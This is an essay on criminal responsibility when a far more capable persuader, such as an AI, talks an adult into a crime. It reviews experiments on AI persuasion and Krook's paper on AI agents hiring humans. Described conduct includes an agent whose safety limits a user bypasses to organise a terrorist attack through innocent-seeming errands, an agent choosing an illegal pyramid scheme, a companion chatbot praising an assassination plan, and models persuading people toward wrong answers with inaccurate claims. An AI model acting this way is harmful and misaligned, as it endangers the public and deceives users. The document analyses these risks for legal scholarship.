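A guardian may be allowed to control the savings of someone with a mild intellectual disability, like the people in Wikler's original example, but criminal courts still convict people with such disabilities. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the US Supreme Court ruled that states may not execute offenders with an intellectual disability. It reasoned that their impairments make them less culpable but don't exempt them from punishment.

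This fits Wikler's own claim that competence depends on the task. It is much easier to see that stabbing a shopkeeper is wrong than to choose a mortgage. An enhanced majority could make mortgages far more complicated without making it any harder to see that stabbing is wrong. They might create new financial crimes that no ordinary adult could recognise, but someone who commits one at another person's request may already be innocent through ignorance.

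A guardian's right to overrule someone also doesn't depend on having influenced them. He may stop his ward from giving away her house even if he had no part in her decision. A court could treat her act as his only if it found that he had used her to do it. An enhanced neighbour who never speaks to her doesn't become responsible for her thefts just by being clever enough to manage her affairs. Germany's BGH similarly reasoned that the nephew's legal status as a child didn't by itself give his uncle control of him.

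The guardian is supposed to act for the ward's benefit, whereas the persuader uses the ordinary adult for his own purposes. If enhanced people had a duty to look after ordinary adults, using one of them to commit a crime would betray that duty, which would be a good reason to punish the persuader more severely. But that betrayal wouldn't determine whether the adult is also guilty.

Wikler was writing about civil liberties, and most of the works that PhilArchive lists as citing his chapter concern moral status. An exception is a 2022 article by Javier Gómez Lanz on how enhancement might affect judgments of guilt and dangerousness in criminal law.

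One part of the argument could still carry over. A guardian may overrule the ward because she can't properly weigh the reasons for and against a decision. If a superior persuader could make a competent adult similarly unable to weigh the reasons for and against a killing, she might lack what she needs to be guilty of it. Whether she does depends on what ability guilt requires and whether a persuader's argument can take it away.

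### Could any reason have stopped her?

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza give an influential account of that ability in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They think a person is responsible for an act only if it comes from a mechanism that is her own and that responds to reasons. A mechanism is the process that leads to the act, such as ordinary deliberation or an irresistible urge. Through this process she must recognise reasons in an understandable pattern, including some moral reasons, but she needn't act on all of them. It is enough that, in at least one possible situation where she has a good reason to do otherwise, the same process would lead her to do otherwise for that reason.

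That standard is easy to meet. The nurse knows that the bottle holds poison and gives the baby a dose because someone much cleverer has convinced her to. She probably meets the standard if she recognises the ordinary reasons against killing and would have stopped if the police had walked in. She is still responsible, even if she weighed those reasons terribly.

It is hard to decide which process led to her act. Her ordinary deliberation responds to reasons, but deliberation guided at every step by this persuader may respond to hardly anything except what the persuader wants. Fischer and Ravizza offer no general formula for telling processes apart, yet whether her act came from a process that responds to reasons depends on which of these we choose.

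A little notation makes the difference clearer. Let $r$ stand for the real reasons for and against an act, $g$ for what the persuader wants her to do, and $f(r,g)$ for what she does. Without a persuader, her choice depends on $r$. If the persuader can get her to do anything at all, then

$$f(r,g)=g,$$

and the real reasons make no difference unless they affect what the persuader wants. This could also be true of a patient who always follows an excellent and honest doctor. But the doctor wants whatever the reasons support, so the patient's choices still follow the reasons by way of the doctor. To tell her from a puppet, it isn't enough to count how often she was persuaded. One would have to know what she would have done if the persuader had wanted the opposite while the reasons stayed the same.

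This version of the relative view is better than one based on a gap alone, because it specifies what effect the gap must have. It also shows how much defenders of the view must prove. A swindler of average intelligence can control someone's choices by controlling all her information, and the law can treat her as ignorant. For the new case, defenders would have to show that a persuader could lead the same informed adult to kill or not to kill, as it pleased, using only true statements and fair-looking arguments.

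Manuel Vargas gives the relative view more support. In *Building Better Beings* (2013), he argues that a person's ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them depends partly on the circumstances. On a quiet afternoon, someone may notice that a stranger needs help, but miss it when hurrying down a noisy street. If the circumstances include other people, a competent adult might have the ability in most company but lose it when a particular persuader is talking to her.

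Vargas doesn't make responsibility depend on a comparison of intelligence, though. Grief or exhaustion could remove the same ability without a persuader. He also thinks the ability we require should depend partly on the purpose of blame, which he takes to be helping people become better at recognising moral reasons and acting on them. Excusing everyone who gives in to a superior argument could work against this purpose by weakening their reason to resist. But if nobody could resist, blaming them would achieve very little.

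An adult can resist a persuader without winning the argument. If she can't find the flaw in an argument for killing someone, she can still end the conversation, ask a friend, or decide that an argument with that conclusion must be wrong somewhere. The 11-year-old in the German case never had to refute his uncle. So a persuader with vastly superior reasoning would also have to prevent the listener from refusing, and it isn't obvious that reasoning alone could do this to someone who already knows that killing is wrong.

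### The same question with scores

Suppose a child scores 40 for ability, an average adult 80, a brilliant adult 130 and a machine 1,000. The threshold for guilt is 60. Someone knowingly commits a crime after a persuader has talked them into it without lies or threats. These invented scores show how the possible rules differ.

| Who is persuaded, and by whom | Threshold of 60 | Gap of at least 40 | Below 60, or gap of at least 100 | Threshold raised to 200 |
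|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child (40) by another child (40) | Excused | Guilty | Excused | Excused |
| Child (40) by average adult (80) | Excused | Excused | Excused | Excused |
| Average adult (80) by brilliant adult (130) | Guilty | Excused | Guilty | Excused |
| Average adult (80) by machine (1,000) | Guilty | Excused | Excused | Excused |
| Brilliant adult (130) by machine (1,000) | Guilty | Excused | Excused | Excused |

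With a fixed threshold of 60, only the child is innocent, and it makes no difference that the machine is more than twelve times as able as the average adult.

A rule based only on the gap in ability has trouble with ordinary human cases. The average adult is 40 points above the child, so the required gap can be at most 40 if the rule is to excuse a child persuaded by such an adult. But the brilliant adult is 50 points above the average one, so the rule would also excuse an average man whom a brilliant friend talks into a robbery. And it would treat a child as guilty if the persuader was another child of the same ability.

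A sensible defender of the relative view would use the combined rule instead. It excuses every child below the threshold and both adults when the machine persuades them, but not the average adult when the brilliant one does. The choice of 100 looks arbitrary, though any figure above 50 and up to 870 would produce the same results, but only because nobody in the example scores between 130 and 1,000. If machines scoring 200, 300 and 400 came first, courts would have to decide which of them could turn an adult into an instrument.

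One could also compare ratios. The average adult has twice the child's score, while the brilliant adult has only about 1.6 times the average adult's. A rule that required a persuader to be at least twice as able would give the results the defender wants in these adult cases. But the ratios depend on where the scale starts. If we add 200 to every score, the gaps stay the same, but the average adult has about 1.17 times the child's score and the brilliant adult about 1.18 times the average adult's. Any ratio low enough to excuse the child would then excuse the average adult too.

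Real intelligence tests have the same limitation. As Cofnas explains, testers usually set the average score at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so a score shows where a person stands in a population. A machine with an IQ of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above the average person, which doesn't mean much when nobody scores anywhere near it.

The last column applies Wikler's rising threshold to guilt. If guilt required a score of 200, no human being could be guilty of anything, even crimes they devised themselves. The threshold for following an enhanced contract could rise to 200 without this result, as long as the threshold for knowing not to kill stayed the same. The society's greater complexity then wouldn't excuse an ordinary killer.

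### What would happen to consent, contracts and votes?

The strongest objection to the relative view is that it could not be confined to crime. If a superior persuader makes an adult incapable of deciding whether to rob a bank, it is hard to see why she should be capable of deciding to have an operation, take out a loan or vote for a candidate on its advice. Every agreement between an ordinary adult and a far more capable machine would be open to doubt, and so would every election in which such machines had helped with the campaign. The adult might lose more than she gained from her new excuse, since other people would have a reason not to rely on her promises. A bank, for example, won't readily lend to someone who can later claim that its software's superior persuasion made her incapable of agreeing to the loan.

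Defenders can reply that the incapacity affects only acts that the superior influence produced. If a woman sees her doctor in the morning and a persuasive machine in the afternoon, her consent to the doctor's treatment is valid even if her agreement with the machine isn't. As *Louth* shows, Australian judges can already set aside a gift because of the giver's special disadvantage in relation to one person, while leaving the giver's other decisions alone. A court could also let the weaker party decide whether to keep a contract, so that a good bargain wouldn't fail just because a machine had proposed it.

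That makes the view much more modest, and it works fairly well for an isolated loan but less well for elections. A voter can't ask for her vote back, and nobody can identify it in a secret ballot, so a court could only annul the whole result or do nothing. Votes also affect everybody, and Estlund observes that the case for letting more competent people take over is especially plausible for such decisions. He doesn't conclude that the argument defeats democracy, but he thinks democracy's defenders have to answer it. Claiming that ordinary adults can't decide for themselves once a superior mind has advised them makes the argument harder to answer.

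The reply also conflicts with den Hartogh's claim that authority to choose must cover whichever choice the person makes. Suppose a machine tries equally hard to talk two equally able women into a killing, and one agrees while the other refuses. Under the reply, the first woman's act belongs to the machine because its influence produced it, while the second woman's refusal is her own. If both had the same ability to choose when facing the machine, this looks like an excuse for a bad choice. A defender could say the machine's success proves the first woman was less able to resist. But then her incapacity depends on something about her, and the second woman's refusal is evidence that the gap between human and machine wasn't enough on its own to cause it.

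Ordinary advice also causes trouble for the excuse. If people consulted a superior machine about most important decisions, it would influence most of what they did, and the excuse would cover most of their actions. A defender could limit the excuse to machines whose purpose is to harm the listener or others. But a court would then rely mainly on the machine's purpose, and the UK Supreme Court held in Field's case in December 2026 that a supplier's secret purpose doesn't by itself make a drinker's choice uninformed.

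Even the modest view requires a court to know what the defendant would have done without the machine, or after talking to a less capable persuader. Researchers studying AI persuasion can assign thousands of volunteers to different persuaders and compare the results, but a criminal court has only one defendant, who met one persuader and has a strong incentive to say she would otherwise have refused.

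## Experiments on how far AI out-persuades people

Since late 2024, researchers have had tens of thousands of people argue with chatbots about politics, quiz answers and charitable giving. In the most useful of these experiments, researchers randomly assign each person to an AI or a human persuader. The two groups are then alike on average, so a difference in how they respond is evidence of a difference between the persuaders.

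### AI against paid, selected and trained humans

In an early comparison, Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold short online debates with either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and gave some of the persuaders personal details about their opponents. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that GPT-4 succeeded 64.4% of the time when it had those details, and that its odds of success were 81.2% higher than those of a human who lacked them. Both figures express the same result, because 64.4 to 35.6 is about 1.81 to 1. The percentage excludes ties between persuaders, so it doesn't mean that GPT-4 changed the minds of 64% of its opponents.

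Salvi's human persuaders had no financial incentive to succeed. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,242 participants in which they did. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers to ten two-option questions, while a persuader in a chat window argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. The persuader was either a person, who earned money for succeeding, or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. The gap was wider for wrong answers, which they accepted 45.7% of the time from Claude and 35.4% from people. In a follow-up, the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 was not clearly more persuasive than humans overall, but it too was better at getting quiz takers to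 accept wrong answers.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3. Their first experiment compared how much four slightly older models and a real campaign video raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that state residents pay. The chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points on average and the video by 13.5. But the video lasted a minute at most, while a typical conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot, so a human canvasser with the same amount of time would have been a fairer comparison.

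Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave the humans a much better chance. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions) and canvassers from a British fundraising firm. Top performers in the selected groups could win £1,000. The debaters chose the ten policy issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Members of the public then had text conversations, typically lasting 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was human. The AI persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

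The table gives average changes in agreement on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had a non-political chat with an AI.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's top performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

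Forty-three of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be chance. No individual worker or debater had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

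All these persuaders were strangers typing to paid volunteers. A friend, or a good salesman in person, might have done better than the experts.

### Speed, facts and training

Much of the AI's lead came from speed. Its average message had 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

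This is a problem for the relative view. At human speed, the AI was about as persuasive as a well-prepared elite debater. Nobody thinks that debating champions turn the people they convince into instruments, even though an ordinary adult is no match for them either. A listener can deal with the AI's advantage in speed by taking a break and looking something up.

The most likely reason speed matters is that it lets the AI make more checkable claims. It made about 37 per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across the groups of persuaders, both human and AI, the average number of claims closely predicted the average effect. The claims may not explain everything, since people also enjoyed talking to the slowed AI less and felt less understood by it.

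Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had already found a similar pattern in a much larger study without human persuaders. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, more than telling them to use stories or appeal to the listener's moral values did. But when Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the same instruction, its effect fell from 17.1 to 12.7 points.

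Training models to persuade also made them more persuasive. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues built a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change the listener's view, and had the chatbot send the highest-scoring of at least 12 candidates. This added 2.3 points to the effect of openly available models and made a fairly small one about as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) also found large gains in small models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding.

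In the 2025 study, personal details about the listener added only about 0.4 points on average, and none of the three ways of using them added as much as one point. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* calls personalisation decisive, largely because of Salvi's debates, but the newer study is far larger and tested several methods. A chatbot may also learn most of what it needs from the listener's replies.

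Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, checkers rated 62% of its claims accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But the falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but became no more persuasive. Accuracy may have fallen because a model told to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones.

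In the 2026 study of expert persuaders, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied. Someone who commits a crime because she believed false claims may be innocent through ignorance, so the relative view is needed only for people persuaded by true claims.

### Changed opinions and changed choices

Most of these experiments measure opinions, and the changes fade. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

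Chatbots can change moral opinions too. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. A chatbot then argued for a harsher or more lenient view. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from about 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale, and it was 6.8 two weeks later. The study is small, and the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer twice. Teng and colleagues report that they checked for this and ruled it out. Still, judging an act slightly less wrong is not the same as agreeing to do it.

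In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) studied AI's effect on people's choices by having AI models ask people in Britain to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Only people who entered their name and email address on a separate website counted as having signed. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

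Giving people information about the issue was the AI's best way to change their opinion of a petition but the worst of eight ways to get them to sign it, though it still increased signatures. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause, so the AI had mainly got them to do something they approved of. This is nearly the opposite of the case of an innocent agent who would refuse if she saw the act clearly.

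Results were similar for charitable donations. In the study of expert persuaders, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. When the researchers offered the same people a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. The participants made a real choice, but hardly anyone thinks it wrong to give a few pence to charity.

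### Agreeing to do something wrong

There is very little evidence on whether AI can get people to do what they think is wrong. The closest experiments mostly test advice or orders, with small stakes or simulated harm.

Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, gave people advice before a task in which they could be dishonest. Advice that encouraged dishonesty made them more dishonest, whether a person or an algorithm had written it, while advice to be honest had no effect. The participants seem to have been more willing to take advice when it gave them an excuse. The algorithm was much weaker than current models.

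People may be less likely to obey a machine than a person. *Employees adhere more to unethical instructions* describes four experiments with 1,701 participants, who consistently followed unethical instructions less when the supervisor was an AI than when it was a human. One reason seems to be that they saw the AI as having less of a mind. If so, the effect could shrink as chatbots become more humanlike.

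Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, had a robot give the orders in a partial repeat of Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which volunteers believe they are giving another person electric shocks. A comparison group took orders from a human. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when robot tells them*, modern versions stop at the tenth button, marked 150 volts, and two people in each group withdrew. The robot was therefore about as effective as the human, although it gave orders without trying to persuade anyone by argument.

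Milgram's results don't suggest that a human authority's influence depended on cleverness either. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 of his original conditions and found that 43.6% of 740 people went on to the highest voltage. It identified eight influences, including how firmly the experimenter gave orders, how legitimate he seemed, how near he was, and whether other people urged the volunteer to stop. Skill in argument wasn't among the 14 features it compared.

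People can also refuse a dishonest request even when complying would earn them money. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, some participants did a task for another person and earned money for following that person's instructions. When told to cheat as much as possible, they were much more likely than AI models to refuse and act honestly.

None of these experiments tests whether an AI can argue an adult into doing something she had earlier called seriously wrong. Such an experiment would be hard to run, because a participant whom a chatbot persuades to harm someone in a laboratory might be trusting the scientist to keep everyone safe, as Orne's acid-throwing volunteers did.

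### If compliance rises from 40% to 48%

Suppose a human persuader makes a request to 100 people and 40 agree, while an AI makes the same request to 100 similar people and 48 agree. These figures don't establish that the AI changed eight people's answers and had no effect on anyone else.

If we could see how each of 100 people would respond to both persuaders, we would find some who would agree either way, some who would refuse either way, and some who would agree only if the AI asked. The AI might also put off some people who would have agreed if a human had asked. The AI's gain of eight is the number who would agree only if the AI asked, minus the number it put off. The table shows the two extremes that fit the figures.

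| Response | Nobody put off | As many as possible put off |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with either persuader | 40 | 0 |
| Refuse both | 52 | 12 |
| Agree only with the AI | 8 | 48 |
| Agree only with the human | 0 | 40 |

The truth is probably much nearer the first column, but some people react against an AI. In the quiz experiment, people sometimes remained confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Afterwards, they accepted 60.5% of its later suggestions instead of 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made no clear difference.

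If the AI put off nobody whom the human would have persuaded, the 52 people who refused the AI would have refused the human too, and 40 of the 48 who agreed with the AI would also have agreed with the human. The other eight agreed only because the AI was more persuasive. A defendant picked at random from the 48 therefore has a one in six chance of being one of those eight, and a court couldn't tell from the experiment whether she was.

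The comparison also depends on what "anyway" means. People who took the quiz alone got about 30% of the answers wrong. The share rose to about 38% when a human argued for the wrong answer and 45% when Claude did. So about two thirds of the wrong answers people gave after Claude argued for them would probably have been wrong without any persuader.

The eight who were moved did something for the AI that they wouldn't have done for the human, but it doesn't follow that they couldn't have refused. If the human had offered everyone £5 and compliance had risen by the same eight points, we would say that the money persuaded people who were close to agreeing. Even 100% compliance wouldn't prove that people were unable to refuse, since nearly everyone passes the salt when asked, though they could all refuse.

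We also can't infer much from an average effect about people who are firmly opposed. Moving someone from a 40% to a 48% chance of agreeing multiplies the odds by about 1.38. If the AI multiplied the odds by the same amount for someone with a 1% chance of agreeing, that chance would rise only to about 1.4%. Real persuasion needn't follow this rule, but the example shows how a persuader could collect many extra signatures and still have almost no effect on someone asked to kill.

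Averages also hide differences between listeners. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their opinion after every message from GPT-5. About half barely changed their opinion. The others shifted substantially early in the conversation, then gradually moved partway back.

### Measuring the capacity to refuse

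To show that a persuader has taken away someone's capacity to refuse, researchers would have to change her reasons for refusing and see whether she responds. They could make the harm worse, pay her more to say no, or let her leave and talk to a friend. If she starts refusing when the harm gets worse, she was still responding to reasons in roughly the way Fischer and Ravizza require for responsibility. If none of these changes leads her to refuse while the AI is talking to her, but they do when a human makes the same request, that would be evidence for the relative view.

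These experiments need many decisions from each person, and the method in Caspar's (2021) *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* could be adapted to collect them. Volunteers work in pairs and swap roles partway through. In each round, the experimenter orders one volunteer to give the other a real, mildly painful shock, and some volunteers earn money for doing so. Since the shocks are real, nobody has to believe a cover story. Researchers can count how often each person refuses and compare conditions. With an ethics committee's approval, an AI persuader could take the experimenter's place, although giving a mild shock to a willing partner is far less serious than committing a crime.

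Researchers could also reverse the persuader's goal and leave everything else the same. Liu and colleagues did this in their quiz by randomly assigning the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. People accepted Claude's answer 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% when it was wrong. Claude's arguments clearly influenced people, but so did whether the answer was correct. If Claude had been able to make people choose whatever answer it argued for, both figures would have been close to 100%.

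People can also learn to resist AI persuasion. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who had role-played a language model in training were afterwards harder for an AI to persuade, across scenarios that included a malicious request for money. The exercise multiplied the odds of successful persuasion by 0.58, which would reduce a 50% success rate to about 37%. The effect was only just statistically significant. But if a short exercise can restore some resistance, it is harder to argue that the AI's greater skill had removed people's ability to resist.

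### Hypersuasion or a ceiling?

In 2024, the philosopher Luciano Floridi introduced the term "hypersuasion" for the much stronger influence he expects from AI systems, which can use large amounts of personal data to tailor messages to each person. Experiments so far give little support to the idea that personal data makes AI more persuasive, but there are better reasons to expect stronger persuasion from AI.

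Developers have mostly trained chatbots to be useful, and the AI in the 2026 study beat world-champion debaters with little more than an instruction to use facts. Models trained intensively to persuade could be more persuasive still. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination had an effect of 15.9 points overall and 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The average effect was 9.4 points.

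The experiments also leave out prolonged contact, which may be a chatbot's greatest opportunity to persuade. A 14-minute talk with a stranger is a poor model of a year of confiding in a companion every day. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, argues that these systems invite people to experience their output as if it came from a person, even when users know that it doesn't, and that this helps explain why chatbots become advisers and companions. Lawsuits over chatbots that allegedly urged adults on involve relationships of this kind.

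The first argument for a ceiling on persuasion is that the effects grow slowly. In the 2025 study, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. At that rate, another 16 points would take ten billion times as much compute. Better training methods can beat this trend, but greater skill has brought modest gains among humans too. Ordinary online workers moved people by 4.7 points, and elite debaters with years of practice, paid research and coaching moved them by 9.7.

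Listeners also limit persuasion. They can take in only so many facts, they may not stay for the argument outside a paid study, and they become wary. Claude began the quiz about 13 points ahead of human persuaders and lost about one point of that lead with each question. The quiz takers were learning which answers to distrust, so a persuader that was always truthful might keep its lead longer.

A listener can stop answering, unlike a chess player, who has to keep moving until the game ends. None of the experiments so far shows that a better argument makes a listener unable to stop.

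The evidence suggests that persuasion in a single conversation with a stranger has a limit well short of control. It is much weaker evidence about how far a chatbot could persuade someone who has come to trust or love it. Such a chatbot could become much more persuasive, but largely through attachment, as Field and Louth did, rather than through better reasoning.

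## Workers hired by AI agents and adults urged on by chatbots

An AI system can involve people in a crime by paying them to run errands without telling them what the errands are for. It doesn't have to persuade them that the crime is a good idea. AI agents, systems that pursue a goal with little supervision, can already hire people through websites such as RentAHuman. One agent used the site to look for someone to hand a cold Pepsi to a man called David outside a club in Barcelona.

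*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) gives this example and asks who would be guilty if such errands were parts of a crime. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 actual tasks on RentAHuman and found six kinds of abuse, including impersonation and credential fraud. Ninety-nine of the tasks had come through channels that let software post directly. A person may still have wanted those tasks done, so we can't tell from the figure how many of them an AI agent thought up itself.

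### Errands that add up to a crime

In Krook's main example, a user bypasses an AI agent's safety limits and has it organise a terrorist attack. The agent hires one person to buy fertiliser and another to buy a backpack. Others rent storage space, find out where a major sporting event will take place, and buy tickets for it. Each errand is legal, and a worker who knows about only one has no reason to suspect the rest. These workers would be innocent for the same reason as the wife in *Saunders and Archer*, who didn't know the apple was poisonous.

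The workers are innocent because they don't know the plan, not because the AI agent is more capable than they are. A human gang leader of ordinary intelligence could divide the plan in the same way, and a brilliant worker who knew only that someone wanted a backpack would be as innocent as a dull one. Either worker would stop being innocent if they learned the plan and carried on. An AI agent might be unusually good at dividing a crime into tasks that don't look suspicious, but it would only be using that ability to keep people ignorant.

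Ignorance does not always excuse a worker. Krook quotes *Johnson v Youden* (1950), in which an English judge said that a helper must know the "essential matters" of the offence to be guilty. Someone who trains a customer to use firearms after learning that the customer plans to rob a bank has that knowledge. A worker who suspects a crime and avoids asking about it may also be guilty, because courts can treat deliberate blindness as knowledge.

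Krook's introduction describes three scenarios. In the first, a user tells an AI agent to make lots of money, and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people to register a company and organise meetings. The user never wanted a crime and is shocked to discover it. In the second, nobody can identify the user, so it is unclear whether the agent followed its instructions. In the third, a user instructs a team of agents, which recruit more agents and human workers. The result resembles a terrorist organisation whose cells know nothing about each other.

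Later in the paper he adds a user who deliberately sets out to commit a crime and a group of users who each contribute to the instructions. In all five scenarios, he considers the hired workers guilty only if they knew enough about the crime.

### Who is left to convict?

Innocent agency normally clears the person who did the act and makes the person behind it the principal. It can do both when a criminal user is behind the errands. The AI agent between the user and the worker poses little difficulty, because it is in the same position as the drone that Peter programmed to grab a wallet. The user also needn't have planned every step, just as Catherine Michael hadn't planned for a five-year-old to find the laudanum.

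In the pyramid scheme, however, the workers are legally innocent, and nobody behind them can be found guilty either. The user wanted something legal, and the developer didn't foresee the scheme. The AI agent chose the illegal method, but no court can convict it. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) notes that no legal system recognises the hiring party on RentAHuman as a person. The Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for insurance actuaries, agrees that AI agents aren't legal persons anywhere, and cites the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin for the view that responsibility goes to the humans or companies the agents act for. That works fairly well for compensation, which often doesn't require a guilty mind, but less well for serious crimes, which usually do.

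Krook considers four parties in each of five scenarios and finds somebody clearly guilty in only one of the 20 outcomes. In nine, the party in question is not liable. That count makes the gap in the law look wider than it is, because five of the nine outcomes concern the AI agent itself, and nobody thinks the law has failed when a tool isn't convicted. The number of scenarios in which every human could escape liability is a more useful measure. On Krook's analysis, that is four of the five if the workers knew nothing. The exception is the one in which the user deliberately orders the crime.

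One option is to hold the person who deployed the agent liable. Krook compares that person to the keeper of a dangerous animal, who must pay for the harm it does under Britain's Animals Act 1971 even if the keeper wasn't careless. Krook would make users strictly liable, without proof of fault, for risks that are common knowledge. This is reasonable for someone who gives an agent a credit card knowing that it has broken the law before. But an agent may do something it has never done before, and an ordinary customer knows far less about its likely behaviour than the company that built it.

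That is an argument for holding the developer responsible instead. Krook borrows the Australian idea of "systems intentionality", under which courts infer a company's state of mind from its policies and practices. A company that released an agent without proper testing might then count as reckless, even if no employee wanted or foresaw the crime. He also proposes strict liability for developers whose systems endanger society as a whole, as with chemical manufacturers. Fines under Article 5 of the EU AI Act already don't require convicting the manipulated user or the machine. A developer might still argue that a user who deliberately defeated its safeguards broke the chain of causation, but Krook would allow this only if the safeguards were good.

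Krook rejects the idea of punishing the AI system itself. If a court banned one instance, the user could open another chat window, and banning the whole model would also punish instances that had done nothing wrong.

He thinks that convicting no one would be unjust to victims and would remove deterrence. But the law already accepts that people can suffer terrible harm without anyone being guilty, as when a wild bear kills a hiker. Many offences are partly defined by a state of mind, so if no person had it, arguably nobody committed the offence, and the victim's remedy is compensation. It makes sense to prosecute the developer when proper testing would have revealed the danger, or the user who ignored a warning. If neither was at fault, convicting one of them just to have a culprit would be worse than convicting nobody.

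Krook would extend strict liability for commonly known risks to the hired workers. This is the least attractive part of his proposal, because it would criminalize people whose ignorance makes them innocent in law. He himself notes that when the user is anonymous, the police may have a strong incentive to go after the worker, the only human they can find. Liability for deliberate blindness already covers workers who had suspicions, without convicting those who had none.

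Suppose an AI system that nobody had told to commit a crime persuades a sane woman to kill her neighbour, and she knows what she is doing. If a court excused her as the system's instrument, it would have no one to whom it could attribute the killing. In *Michael*, calling the five-year-old innocent still left Catherine Michael to convict. The lack of a principal doesn't prove that the woman is guilty, since courts acquit insane killers without needing another culprit. But it means she couldn't be an innocent agent in the full sense, so she would need an excuse that doesn't require a principal, such as insanity.

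### Jaswant Singh Chail and the chatbot he called Sarai

On Christmas morning in 2021, a police officer saw Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, walking through the private grounds of Windsor Castle in a metal mask, carrying a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to attempting to injure or alarm the sovereign, having an offensive weapon and making threats to kill. Hilliard (2023), in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, reviews the evidence in detail.

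On 2 December Chail had joined Replika, an app for creating artificial companions, and created one called Sarai. The BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen* reports that they exchanged more than 5,000 messages. Chail told Sarai that he was an assassin, and later that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. According to Krook, the chatbot answered that it was impressed and that the plan was very wise. On 22 December Chail asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and the chatbot reassured him that this would be all right.

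But Chail had the plan before he created the chatbot. He told a psychiatrist that he formed it in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre, in which British-led troops shot Indian civilians. He applied for several military and police jobs that year, at least partly to get closer to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on 9 November, about three weeks before he created Sarai.

Sarai's messages encouraged the crime, but they may also have helped to stop it. On 11 December, when Chail said that he would probably die, the chatbot replied that his purpose was to live. He told the police that he had remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds, realised that he wasn't a killer, and given himself up. The judge seems to have accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan.

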